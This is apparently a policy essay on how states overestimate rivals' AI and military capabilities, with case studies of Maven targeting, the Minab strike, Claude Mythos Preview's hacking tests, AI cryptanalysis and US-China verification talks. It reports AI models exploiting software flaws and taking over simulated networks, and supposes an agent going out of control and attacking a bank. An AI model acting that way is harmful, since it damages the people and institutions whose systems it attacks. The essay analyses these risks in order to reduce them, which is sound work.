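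Epoch AI is a small research organization, so its tasks provide little direct evidence about armed forces. But they show that an AI system can score well on tests and still have poor judgment on open-ended work. Much of a military staff's work is open-ended, and staff can't always check afterward whether an answer was right.

### The people and machines around the model

A model that did such work well would still need to fit into a military organization. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) argues that a system that sorts data for commanders may be "worse than useless" if it misses something important or presents it confusingly, because it would give them false confidence. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew misread information from an advanced combat system. The commentary attributes this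 to user error and a badly designed display. Testing only the system's radar and computers would not have revealed the danger.

A lack of good data can be another obstacle. Panter doubts that there is enough data to train a trustworthy autonomous air defense network larger than Israel's Iron Dome, and adds that the Pentagon often lacks the large, clean and secure datasets that AI products need. An analyst who ignored these problems would expect too much from an army with a good model. But armies can fix such problems, so assuming that they will last could leave the analyst surprised.

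### Maven in the Iran war

Even combat may not show what an army can do with AI. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, brings together intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. The United States and Israel used it when they attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After the first day, that averages a little over 400 a day.

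These figures are good evidence that the campaign was fast, but weaker evidence that AI made it fast. To measure Maven's contribution, a rival would need to know how many targets the same forces would have struck without it. Planners may have chosen many of the first day's targets long before, and the pace also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available.

The public knows much less about accuracy. On the first day, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that American intelligence records still described what had been on the site before. An error rate can't be calculated from one strike, and there is no public count of mistakes.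 If 1 percent of the 13,000 strikes had hit the wrong target, there would have been 130 such mistakes, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

The AI's role at Minab is also unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had mostly worked as designed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether faster work left too little time to check the record, or whether the same record would have misled people working more slowly.

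Some people drew conclusions well before this evidence appeared. Within a month of the strike, a Ukrainian drone developer said it had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using AI more to check intelligence, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026). Its commanders evidently still thought AI was useful, but that doesn't show how well the new checks work.

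A Chinese analyst could misread this record in either direction. Striking many targets is different from finding one that moves and hides, and the totals do not separate the two. An analyst who overlooked this might conclude from the first day's total that American AI could find and destroy China's mobile missile launchers. China could also do more than Iran to attack the satellites and networks that Maven depends on.

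The analyst might instead conclude from Minab and the course of the war that Maven is of little use, since Iran was still fighting nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Maven may have worked well without winning the war, because choosing targets quickly doesn't make an enemy give up.

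## How do public claims about AI change what rivals believe?

In a 2020 roundtable introduced by Horowitz and colleagues, the engineer Missy Cummings argued that a country may gain as much from pretending to have advanced AI as from having it. Pretending is fairly easy, she wrote, and a rival that believes it may spend heavily trying to copy something nobody can build, and may also pay for defenses against a threat that doesn't exist. She compared this to missile defense, where balloons that look like warheads can trick a defender into wasting interceptors.

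Cummings also thought AI could do much less than people believed. It did well at games such as chess and Go, where the computer can know all the possible moves, but she expected it to be extremely unreliable in the uncertainty of war. This was a reasonable judgment in 2020. Since then, companies have begun running driverless taxis, and AI models have learned to navigate and take over simulated company networks.

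Her argument about pretending doesn't depend on these limits and has held up better. Outsiders still can't test an unreleased model or a secret military system, so claims about those are about as hard to check as they were in 2020. But a company can't exaggerate for long about a model that anyone can download and test.

A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used Cummings's argument against warnings of an "AI gap" with China. But the argument shows only that a rival could be bluffing, not that it is. The article's better evidence was that the United States and its allies still dominated the chip supply and that over 85 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed there.

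### Who gains from exaggeration?

Most people who make public claims about AI have reasons to exaggerate what it can do, and many also have reasons to play it down.

| Who makes the claim | Reasons to overstate | Reasons to understate |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | To attract investors, customers and staff | To avoid regulation, or to keep a discovery secret |
| Military contractors | To win orders | To protect sales of older products that AI might replace |
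| Armed forces | To deter a rival, or to get money by pointing to the rival's AI | To surprise an enemy, or to protect existing units |
| Politicians | To attack opponents for falling behind | To reassure voters and defend their own record |
| Safety advocates | To win support for rules | To avoid speeding up a race, or to keep AI out of weapons |

The effect also depends on whose AI the claim describes. When a company praises its own model, foreign governments may overestimate that model. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, he was more likely to mislead the US government.

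A speaker's motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. In the fall of 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reportedly judged that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. China's Foreign Ministry called this speculation meant to smear China, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Both had motives, since the British agency's job is to warn of such threats and the ministry's is to defend China. The forecast was still plausible, because by October a Chinese model could turn published security fixes into working attacks.

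Rivals discount claims from people they distrust. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* quotes a Chinese outlet that called Anthropic one of Silicon Valley's loudest promoters of the "China AI threat narrative." A reader who believes this might dismiss Anthropic's claims about its own models as more propaganda, or might think the company serves American policy and fear its models more.

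### Why demonstrations persuade

A bluffer can easily make announcements, so rivals have reason to give more weight to actions a bluffer would be unlikely to take and to demonstrations a bluffer couldn't perform. People believed Khrushchev's boasts about missile production partly because the Soviet Union had tested a missile. But states can also stage demonstrations, as the Pentagon planned to do so that a missile defense test would look like a hit, so observers learn most from results they can check themselves.

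Claims about software flaws are unusually easy to check. If a company says that its AI has found a way to crash a program, the program's developers can try it. But once they know about the flaw, they can fix it so that attackers can no longer use it. Companies that want to protect software therefore have good reason to reveal the flaws they find, while spy agencies that want to exploit them have good reason to keep quiet. A government that looks only at public demonstrations may miss a rival's most dangerous abilities, and a government that knows some abilities are kept secret may imagine ones the rival doesn't have.

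### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model publicly, but it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

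The company described three examples that the software's developers had already fixed:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.
- Several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The model found them and combined them by itself.

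Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many flaws that developers had not fixed yet. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but changing a single letter of the document produces a different hash. Anthropic could therefore publish the details later and prove that it had already written them down in April. A company that had invented its findings would risk embarrassment when it had to reveal them.

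Other parts of the announcement are weaker signals. Anthropic gave up income by not selling the model widely, but the restriction also made the model seem more impressive. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, but it set the model's price itself, so the credits probably cost it less than that. It also donated $4 million in cash to groups working on the security of free software.

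Britain's AI Security Institute soon ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking problems. Before April 2025, no model could solve any problems at that level. Mythos was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack that Kimi K3 later attempted. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, that involves industrial equipment. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended network.

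*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing." Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had a reason to belittle the announcement. He had also issued frightening warnings himself, writing in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (Platformer, *Sam Altman's second thoughts*). Warnings like these can help sell a company's products even when they are sincere.

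### How governments reacted

The White House responded to Mythos by making companies get what amounted to its approval before releasing their most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The pressure also affected companies other than Anthropic. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

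Chinese experts began discussing Mythos within days. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected their reactions, which ranged from doubts about Chinese laboratories' business models to reasons not to worry yet about thieves emptying WeChat payment accounts. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reported that by August, Chinese officials thought such models could serve as offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access. The Next Web reported that Chinese officials were drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first, but had no immediate plans to use them.

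The officials were right that a model able to find and exploit flaws could help an attacker. The public fixes to OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux also protect Chinese users, but Anthropic and its American partners could learn about a flaw before China did. China had no way to know whether anyone told an American spy agency about it. Anthropic had added to such suspicions by writing in the announcement that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology."

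China's AI companies aimed to match Mythos. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. But Chinese laboratories were already trying to catch up with American ones, so his prediction doesn't show that the Mythos announcement made them work faster.

### Was the claim inflated?

Anthropic's main claims held up well. Developers had fixed the three flaws it described, though outsiders at first had to take the figure of "thousands" largely on trust. In the British tests, Mythos sometimes completed an attack that the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. The tests did not compare it directly with human hackers, so they don't prove that it surpassed nearly all of them.

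Later tests made the claim look less exaggerated. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Anyone who had dismissed the model in April because it failed Cooling Tower would have been wrong within weeks. Anthropic had warned that such abilities would soon spread to other models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos shortly afterward.

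The institute itself had underestimated how fast AI's hacking abilities would improve. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then both went well beyond the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

A foreign government could still have overestimated Mythos by assuming that it could break into well-defended military networks. Neither Anthropic's examples nor the British tests showed that it could.

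### When a true warning speeds up a rival

An accurate warning can still have bad effects. Haotian Ding, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, describes a mathematical model in which a laboratory has found proof that its AI can do something dangerous. The laboratory can stay silent or publish a warning, which helps defenders protect themselves. A competitor then decides whether to keep to its planned schedule or speed up its research, which Ding calls "pursuit".

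When a laboratory warns of a danger it has proved is real, a competitor still doesn't know how advanced the laboratory's research is. The competitor has to guess, and it knows that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. The competitor wants to speed up only if the laboratory is likely to be advanced, because it would then gain more by catching up.

Suppose that 60 percent of the laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced (q = 0.6), and that pursuit is worthwhile for the competitor if it thinks a laboratory is at least 40 percent likely to be advanced (u = 0.4). If the competitor pursues, an advanced laboratory loses 2 units (K_H) and a less advanced one loses 1 unit (K_L), because the advanced laboratory has a bigger lead to lose. Preparing a warning sets a laboratory back between 0 and 5 units (C), with every amount in that range equally likely. The reward for publishing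 (b) includes the benefit of preventing an accident and any outside payment or publicity.

If the reward is 1.4 and the competitor never speeds up, advanced and less advanced laboratories both publish a warning 28 percent of the time (1.4 ÷ 5). Then 60 percent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so the competitor would do better to speed up. But if it always speeds up, an advanced laboratory would never publish a warning, because it would lose 2 units to gain 1.4. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and the competitor would have no reason to speed up.

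The two sides' choices fit together only if the competitor speeds up some of the time. Ding's formula gives the reward at which it would always do so:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u) = 2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 ÷ 0.2 = 2.8

Below that level, the chance of pursuit is the reward divided by 2.8, so a reward of 1.4 gives a 50 percent chance and a reward of 2.1 gives a 75 percent chance.

| | Reward of 1.4 | Reward of 2.1 |
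|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish a warning | 8% | 12% |
| Less advanced laboratories that publish a warning | 18% | 27% |
| Competitor's belief that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the competitor speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Dangerous findings that lead to both a warning and pursuit | 6% | 13.5% |

The higher reward brings more warnings, but the competitor's belief stays at 40 percent because the competitor also speeds up more often. If it still sped up only half the time, more of the advanced laboratories would publish, and its belief would rise to about 51 percent. It would then want to speed up every time. But as it becomes more likely to speed up, advanced laboratories become more reluctant to publish, which brings the belief back to 40 percent. Someone who studied only the competitor's belief would miss this change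 in its behavior.

Warnings can still make the world safer in this model. If a laboratory's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would also hurt it, it will publish only when the warning's protection outweighs the danger of encouraging rivals to pursue the technology. But outside rewards can make it worthwhile to publish warnings that do more harm than good.

The option to warn privately can reduce pursuit. If the laboratory in the example could also warn defenders privately, for a reward of 1.2 rather than the 1.4 it gets for warning publicly, the chance of pursuit after a public warning would fall from 50 to 10 percent.

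The evidence that real laboratories behave this way is limited. Ding reports that OpenAI began a special effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that news of progress can speed up a competitor, but the rumors were not a safety warning. OpenAI gave more security experts access to its hacking tools shortly after the Mythos announcement, but it had started that program in February. Ding accepts that one can't tell from public records whether Anthropic changed OpenAI's release schedule.

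In Ding's model, the competitor is another laboratory, which can rely on the proof in a warning and calculates the odds correctly. A foreign government may be unable to check the proof, or may forget that advanced laboratories often stay silent. In the example, a government that forgot this would think that 60 percent of warnings came from advanced laboratories and would always speed up.

Ding notes that a company may invest less if it learns that its competitor's lead is too big to overcome. A government that fears domination can't withdraw from the competition, and might respond to the same news by considering an attack. It can also spy, sabotage a rival's project, build more weapons, or order its own laboratories to publish or keep quiet.

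### Secret discoveries about encryption

AI developers have demonstrated some of AI's progress in breaking codes openly and kept some of it secret. HAWK was a proposed American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to resist future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when the AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so Anthropic could publish the attack without endangering anyone, which let foreign experts judge the result for themselves.

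Later discoveries concerned encryption already in use. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current systems. It urged operators of sensitive government networks to switch quickly to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat."

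Many people read more into the NSA's warning than it said. Musk wrote that "older protocols are no longer secure," and Bitcoin fell to a two-year low. Segal's *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* points out that the NSA had called the discoveries a significant threat alongside the existing danger from quantum computers. A danger can be significant over several years without being immediate, so the two official statements were compatible. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that rumors had already spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with big implications for encryption.

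The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) places the request weeks before rumors that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. Google had also paused such work, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping the companies guard against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

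On December 5 the two companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected encryption and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

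This secrecy makes it harder for criminals and foreign spies to use the weaknesses before banks and governments replace their encryption. It also means China cannot tell which systems are weak, how much easier they have become to break, or how long the Americans have known. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A cautious Chinese official might assume the worst, that the NSA can already read messages it intercepted years ago. If the official is wrong, American secrecy will have helped cause the overestimate.

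The calmer American message reached Chinese readers through The Paper's *US Government: Latest AI Advances Not Yet an "Immediate and Widespread Threat" to Encryption* (2026). But China's intelligence services have little reason to believe what the US says about its own code-breaking.

Secrecy may not keep China from making similar discoveries, since the companies have already revealed that there is something to find. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Tests of China's own proposed encryption standards support his view. In the first two months, researchers reported 556 problems, 63 of which Chinese AI models helped find, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Those standards are experimental, so the results don't show that Chinese models could break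 the encryption in use.

A source told Reuters that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The 90-day estimate is for models in general and may not apply to code-breaking. But a long pause could let China catch up while Chinese officials still believed the Americans were far ahead.

Switching to post-quantum encryption would protect China's future messages whether or not its officials have overestimated the NSA. Messages the NSA has already intercepted would remain vulnerable, so China would still have to guess which of its secrets the Americans know.

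## What could bring beliefs closer to the truth?

Information can correct an overestimate only if the people who hold it are willing to change their minds. *Risks of Racing* (Tiedens, 2026), an August study from the think tank CSIS, suggests that Russian and Chinese leaders may not be. Tiedens used historical sources, workshops with experts and four scenarios to judge how Moscow and Beijing would see an American and British nuclear buildup. The study found their sense of threat "relatively inelastic", meaning that it would change little in response to what the United States and its allies did. It attributes this to domestic factors and long-standing distrust.

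This finding applies only partly to AI. The study examines how Russia and China would react if the West built more weapons, not how they would react if they learned they had overestimated one. How threatened they feel also depends heavily on what they think the United States wants. Beliefs about what a technology can do have sometimes changed much faster. American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers fell sharply within months in 1961, and DeepSeek changed many American minds about Chinese AI in a week. But the American missile buildup continued after the estimates fell, so correcting a belief may not change policy.

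Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship between China and the United States. Two governments can badly misread each other and still resist correction.

The proposed remedies correct different errors, and each could give away secrets.

| Remedy | Error it can correct | Who must cooperate | What it could leak |
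|---|---|---|---|
| Better intelligence | Wrong numbers and dates | Nobody in the rival state | Spies and methods, if officials publish what they learned |
| Published ranges and dissents | Worst cases mistaken for forecasts | Intelligence agencies and the politicians who quote them | What the agencies don't know |
| Independent or joint tests | Inflated or selective scores | Developers and, for joint tests, both governments | Test questions and ways to get more out of a model |
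| Confidential reports of dangerous capabilities | Wrong guesses based on silence | Laboratories and at least one government | The fact that a dangerous ability exists |
| Confidence-building measures | Mistakes about intentions and military use | Both armed forces | How those forces would behave in a clash |

### Why nobody can count AI like missiles

The Corona satellites could correct the belief in a missile gap because they photographed objects that were large, slow to build and useful for only one purpose. A silo holds one missile, so counting silos gives a good estimate of how many missiles a country can fire from them. The now-expired New START treaty also allowed up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried.

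A data center is just as hard to hide, but it shows only how much computing power a country has. The same chips can be used to design medicines or to search for flaws in a power grid. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy without limit, and an update can change what the model can do without changing how the building looks.

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre expected that moving military power into software would make it harder for leaders to judge who was stronger. They also thought AI might make this easier by helping governments collect and analyze intelligence. In Epoch AI's tests, two Claude models' analysis of data centers is some evidence that AI could help in this way.

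Spying also makes a rival's AI harder to judge. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that a state can't be sure what AI its rival has developed or stolen, or how much the rival knows about the state's own AI. In 2023 Americans discovered that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside critical infrastructure for years. A government that doesn't know a rival has stolen its best model will underestimate that rival.

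Intelligence agencies can learn a lot by combining satellite photographs with tests of the models that a rival releases. But they need spies, intercepted messages and observations of military exercises to learn what the rival's armed forces do with AI. That evidence is the hardest to get, and it matters most for judging the capabilities those forces have fielded.

### Publishing the doubts

An agency can reduce exaggeration by publishing how unsure it is and which colleagues disagree. This has often failed because readers ignored the doubts. For example, few people noticed the footnote that qualified the 1958 missile estimate. Doubts can also be dropped before publication, as when the CIA released a public version of its judgments on Iraq in October 2002 that left out many of the qualifications in the secret version.

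A range of estimates is harder to misuse if analysts explain what each end would imply. Cottier and Bye's highest figure for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia is almost four times their lowest, but either figure supports the conclusion that Colossus 2 is much larger.

Agencies could also give separate odds for each condition that must hold for a rival's AI to be a threat. Suppose analysts think there is an 80 percent chance that a rival's model can find serious flaws in military networks. If it can, they think there is a 50 percent chance that the rival's armed forces have put it into service. If they have, there is a 30 percent chance that it would work against alert defenders. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12 percent. A newspaper that printed only the 80 percent would be presenting what the model can do as something the rival's forces can already do with it. Separate figures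 would also let an agency that disagrees show which number it rejects.

### Testing together

A Chinese official has reason to doubt the US Commerce Department's tests of Chinese models, and would have more reason to believe a test that Chinese scientists helped run. The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar with nuclear explosions in 1988. American officials had said the Soviet Union was probably breaking a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Many seismologists thought the officials were overestimating the size of the explosions, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. Each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. Two years later, after agreeing on detailed rules for checking, both countries ratified the treaty that contained the limit.

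Government AI testers already cooperate, but mostly within a group of American allies and partners. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of AI safety institutes that did not include China. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Britain and the United States also worked together on the 2026 assessment of Kimi K3.

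American and Chinese testers could start by testing models that anyone can download, so neither side would have to reveal a secret model. They could then find out whether they disagree about the models or only about how to test them. They would still have to protect some of their methods, since a prompt that gets better performance out of a model could also help an attacker.

Testing secret models would be much harder. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* recommends "structured transparency", in which states prove agreed facts about a system without exposing its details. For example, a host country could run a visitor's test on its own computers and release only the score. A cryptographic hash of the model could later show that the host was still using the file it had tested. But a hash can't prove that the host has no better model elsewhere. The nuclear scientists had an easier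 job because a large underground explosion shakes the ground.

### Private warnings

A laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its model can tell a government without telling the public. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. In Ding's mathematical model, a competitor was less likely to speed up after a public warning if a private warning had also been possible.

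These reports go to officials on the laboratory's own side, so they don't correct a foreign government's beliefs. Someone would have to share some of the information with that government, and it would have to believe what it was told. China, for example, has little reason to trust American assurances about code-breaking.

A warning about a flaw in the recipient's own systems is more convincing, because the recipient can check it. It can also show that the sender is sincere, since an American agency that warned China about such a flaw would lose a way to spy on China. Governments will seldom want to send such warnings for the same reason.

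### Rules for machines that meet

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as notification or inspection, that lowers the chance of misreading a rival. Horowitz and Scharre proposed several for military AI. Some are talks between scholars or between military officers. Another, based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies, would set out how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet a rival's forces. States could also mark their autonomous vehicles, keep them out of certain areas, and promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches.

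These measures mainly address mistakes about intentions. If an uncrewed boat turns suddenly toward a destroyer, the destroyer's crew may think someone ordered an attack. Agreed rules would make the boat's behavior easier to interpret, but a navy that knew exactly how the boat would react could use that knowledge to trap or block it.

The proposal most relevant to overestimates is for armed forces to reveal more about how they test AI. Horowitz and Scharre warned of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in which countries field poorly tested systems because they fear that others will do so first. If a military could see that its rival still had a year of testing ahead, it would have less reason to hurry. But it would also learn when the rival would be unprepared, so the rival has good reason to keep its schedule secret.

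Some of what they wrote in 2021 about AI's limits is out of date. They thought even the best systems could not understand broad guidance, which AI agents now follow every day. Their point that software is hard to judge has not become outdated in the same way.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials expected the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has as good a reason to say little as Washington has to take part.

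China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

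Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments agreed to create the alert channel and a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence.

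If an American AI agent got out of control and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick message through the channel could keep Chinese officials from mistakenly assuming that the US government had ordered the attack. However, a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

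*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the next summit that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could do more than anything else on the agenda to help each country judge the other's models, but sharing testing methods is a much smaller step than sharing test results.

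After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He left the scope unclear, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions. Neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping such a promise, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't. At the meeting, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

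Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a cautiously hopeful assessment of such efforts. It reports that cooperation on AI has made modest progress in reducing nuclear risks outside formal treaties, and suggests that agreements about AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than other agreements about AI or nuclear forces. The treaties themselves are in trouble, since New START has no successor and the 2026 conference on the Nonproliferation Treaty ended without agreement.

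### When the truth makes things worse

Correcting an overestimate of a state's strength can expose its weakness. Saddam Hussein left others unsure about his weapons mainly because he feared Iran. A state whose weakness is exposed may also try to gain the advantage it was thought to have. The exposure of Khrushchev's bluff was probably one reason he sent missiles to Cuba.

A correction can also remove a useful deterrent. Suppose Chinese leaders hesitate to invade Taiwan partly because they overestimate what AI would do for the American navy. An honest account of the Pentagon's trouble putting AI into service would make them less hesitant. But the same overestimate may make them fear for their nuclear missiles, and American officials can't correct one fear without correcting the other.

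People who learn that a threat was exaggerated may stop watching it. This is especially risky with AI because a correction can go out of date within weeks, as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 did.

Rivals that learn the truth may also discover that they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, revealing capabilities makes a race safer when one state is far ahead but can make it more dangerous when the gap is small. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards of winning are high, the two can avoid a race only when the gap is neither too large nor too small. The lagging state must be close enough for its threat to resume racing to make the leader keep its side of the bargain, but presumably not so close that it would rather try to win. If the lagging state has overestimated the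 leader, learning the truth could therefore make a bargain possible or ruin one. The bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring, so the two sides could tolerate some uncertainty.

Certainty about a large gap could be dangerous too. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that a state that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures, even nuclear ones. Doubt about who is ahead gives both sides a reason to be careful. This argument is plausible, but doubt can also frighten a state into acting on its worst-case estimate, as happened with the invasion of Iraq.

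These objections are weakest when the mistaken belief is that a rival's AI could soon destroy a country's nuclear forces. If China believed this about American AI, the United States might gain some bargaining power in a crisis. But the United States already has enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack on itself, and the belief could lead China to put its missiles on higher alert.

### What testers could add to their reports

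Testers can't control how foreign governments read their reports, but they can make some misreadings harder.

| What to state | Misreading it would prevent |
|---|---|
| The date, the exact version of the model and who can use it | Treating an old or restricted model as the one in general use |
| Tools, computing time, number of attempts and any safeguards | Mistaking a weak effort or a refusal for a lack of skill |
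| Who the human experts were, and whether anyone timed them | Assuming that a model that passes an "expert-level" test is better than experts |
| Whether the test had defenders and what help the model received | Expecting the same result against a prepared opponent |
| What an armed force would still need before using the model | Confusing model capability with fielded capability |

Reporting the number of attempts is especially important. By a standard statistical method, seven successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, are compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 93 percent. Readers who saw only "70 percent" would not know how uncertain that figure is.

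The figure of roughly 20 hours for an expert to complete The Last Ones is an estimate. Timing several experts on the same network would give a firmer human baseline and show how much their times vary, but it would be expensive because each expert would need several days.

The 1958 footnote suggests that testers should put the most important limits in the same sentence as the score. They could write, for example, "The model took over a simulated company network with no defenders in seven of ten attempts, after we gave it a way in." A journalist could still leave out the limits, but would have to cut them from the sentence, not just ignore a footnote.

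Testers usually don't know how their own armed forces use a model, and probably couldn't publish it if they did. But they can list what the test left out, such as military networks, damaged communications and officers who have to approve each step. This list would give a rival little to use in an attack, because it describes the test rather than the armed forces.
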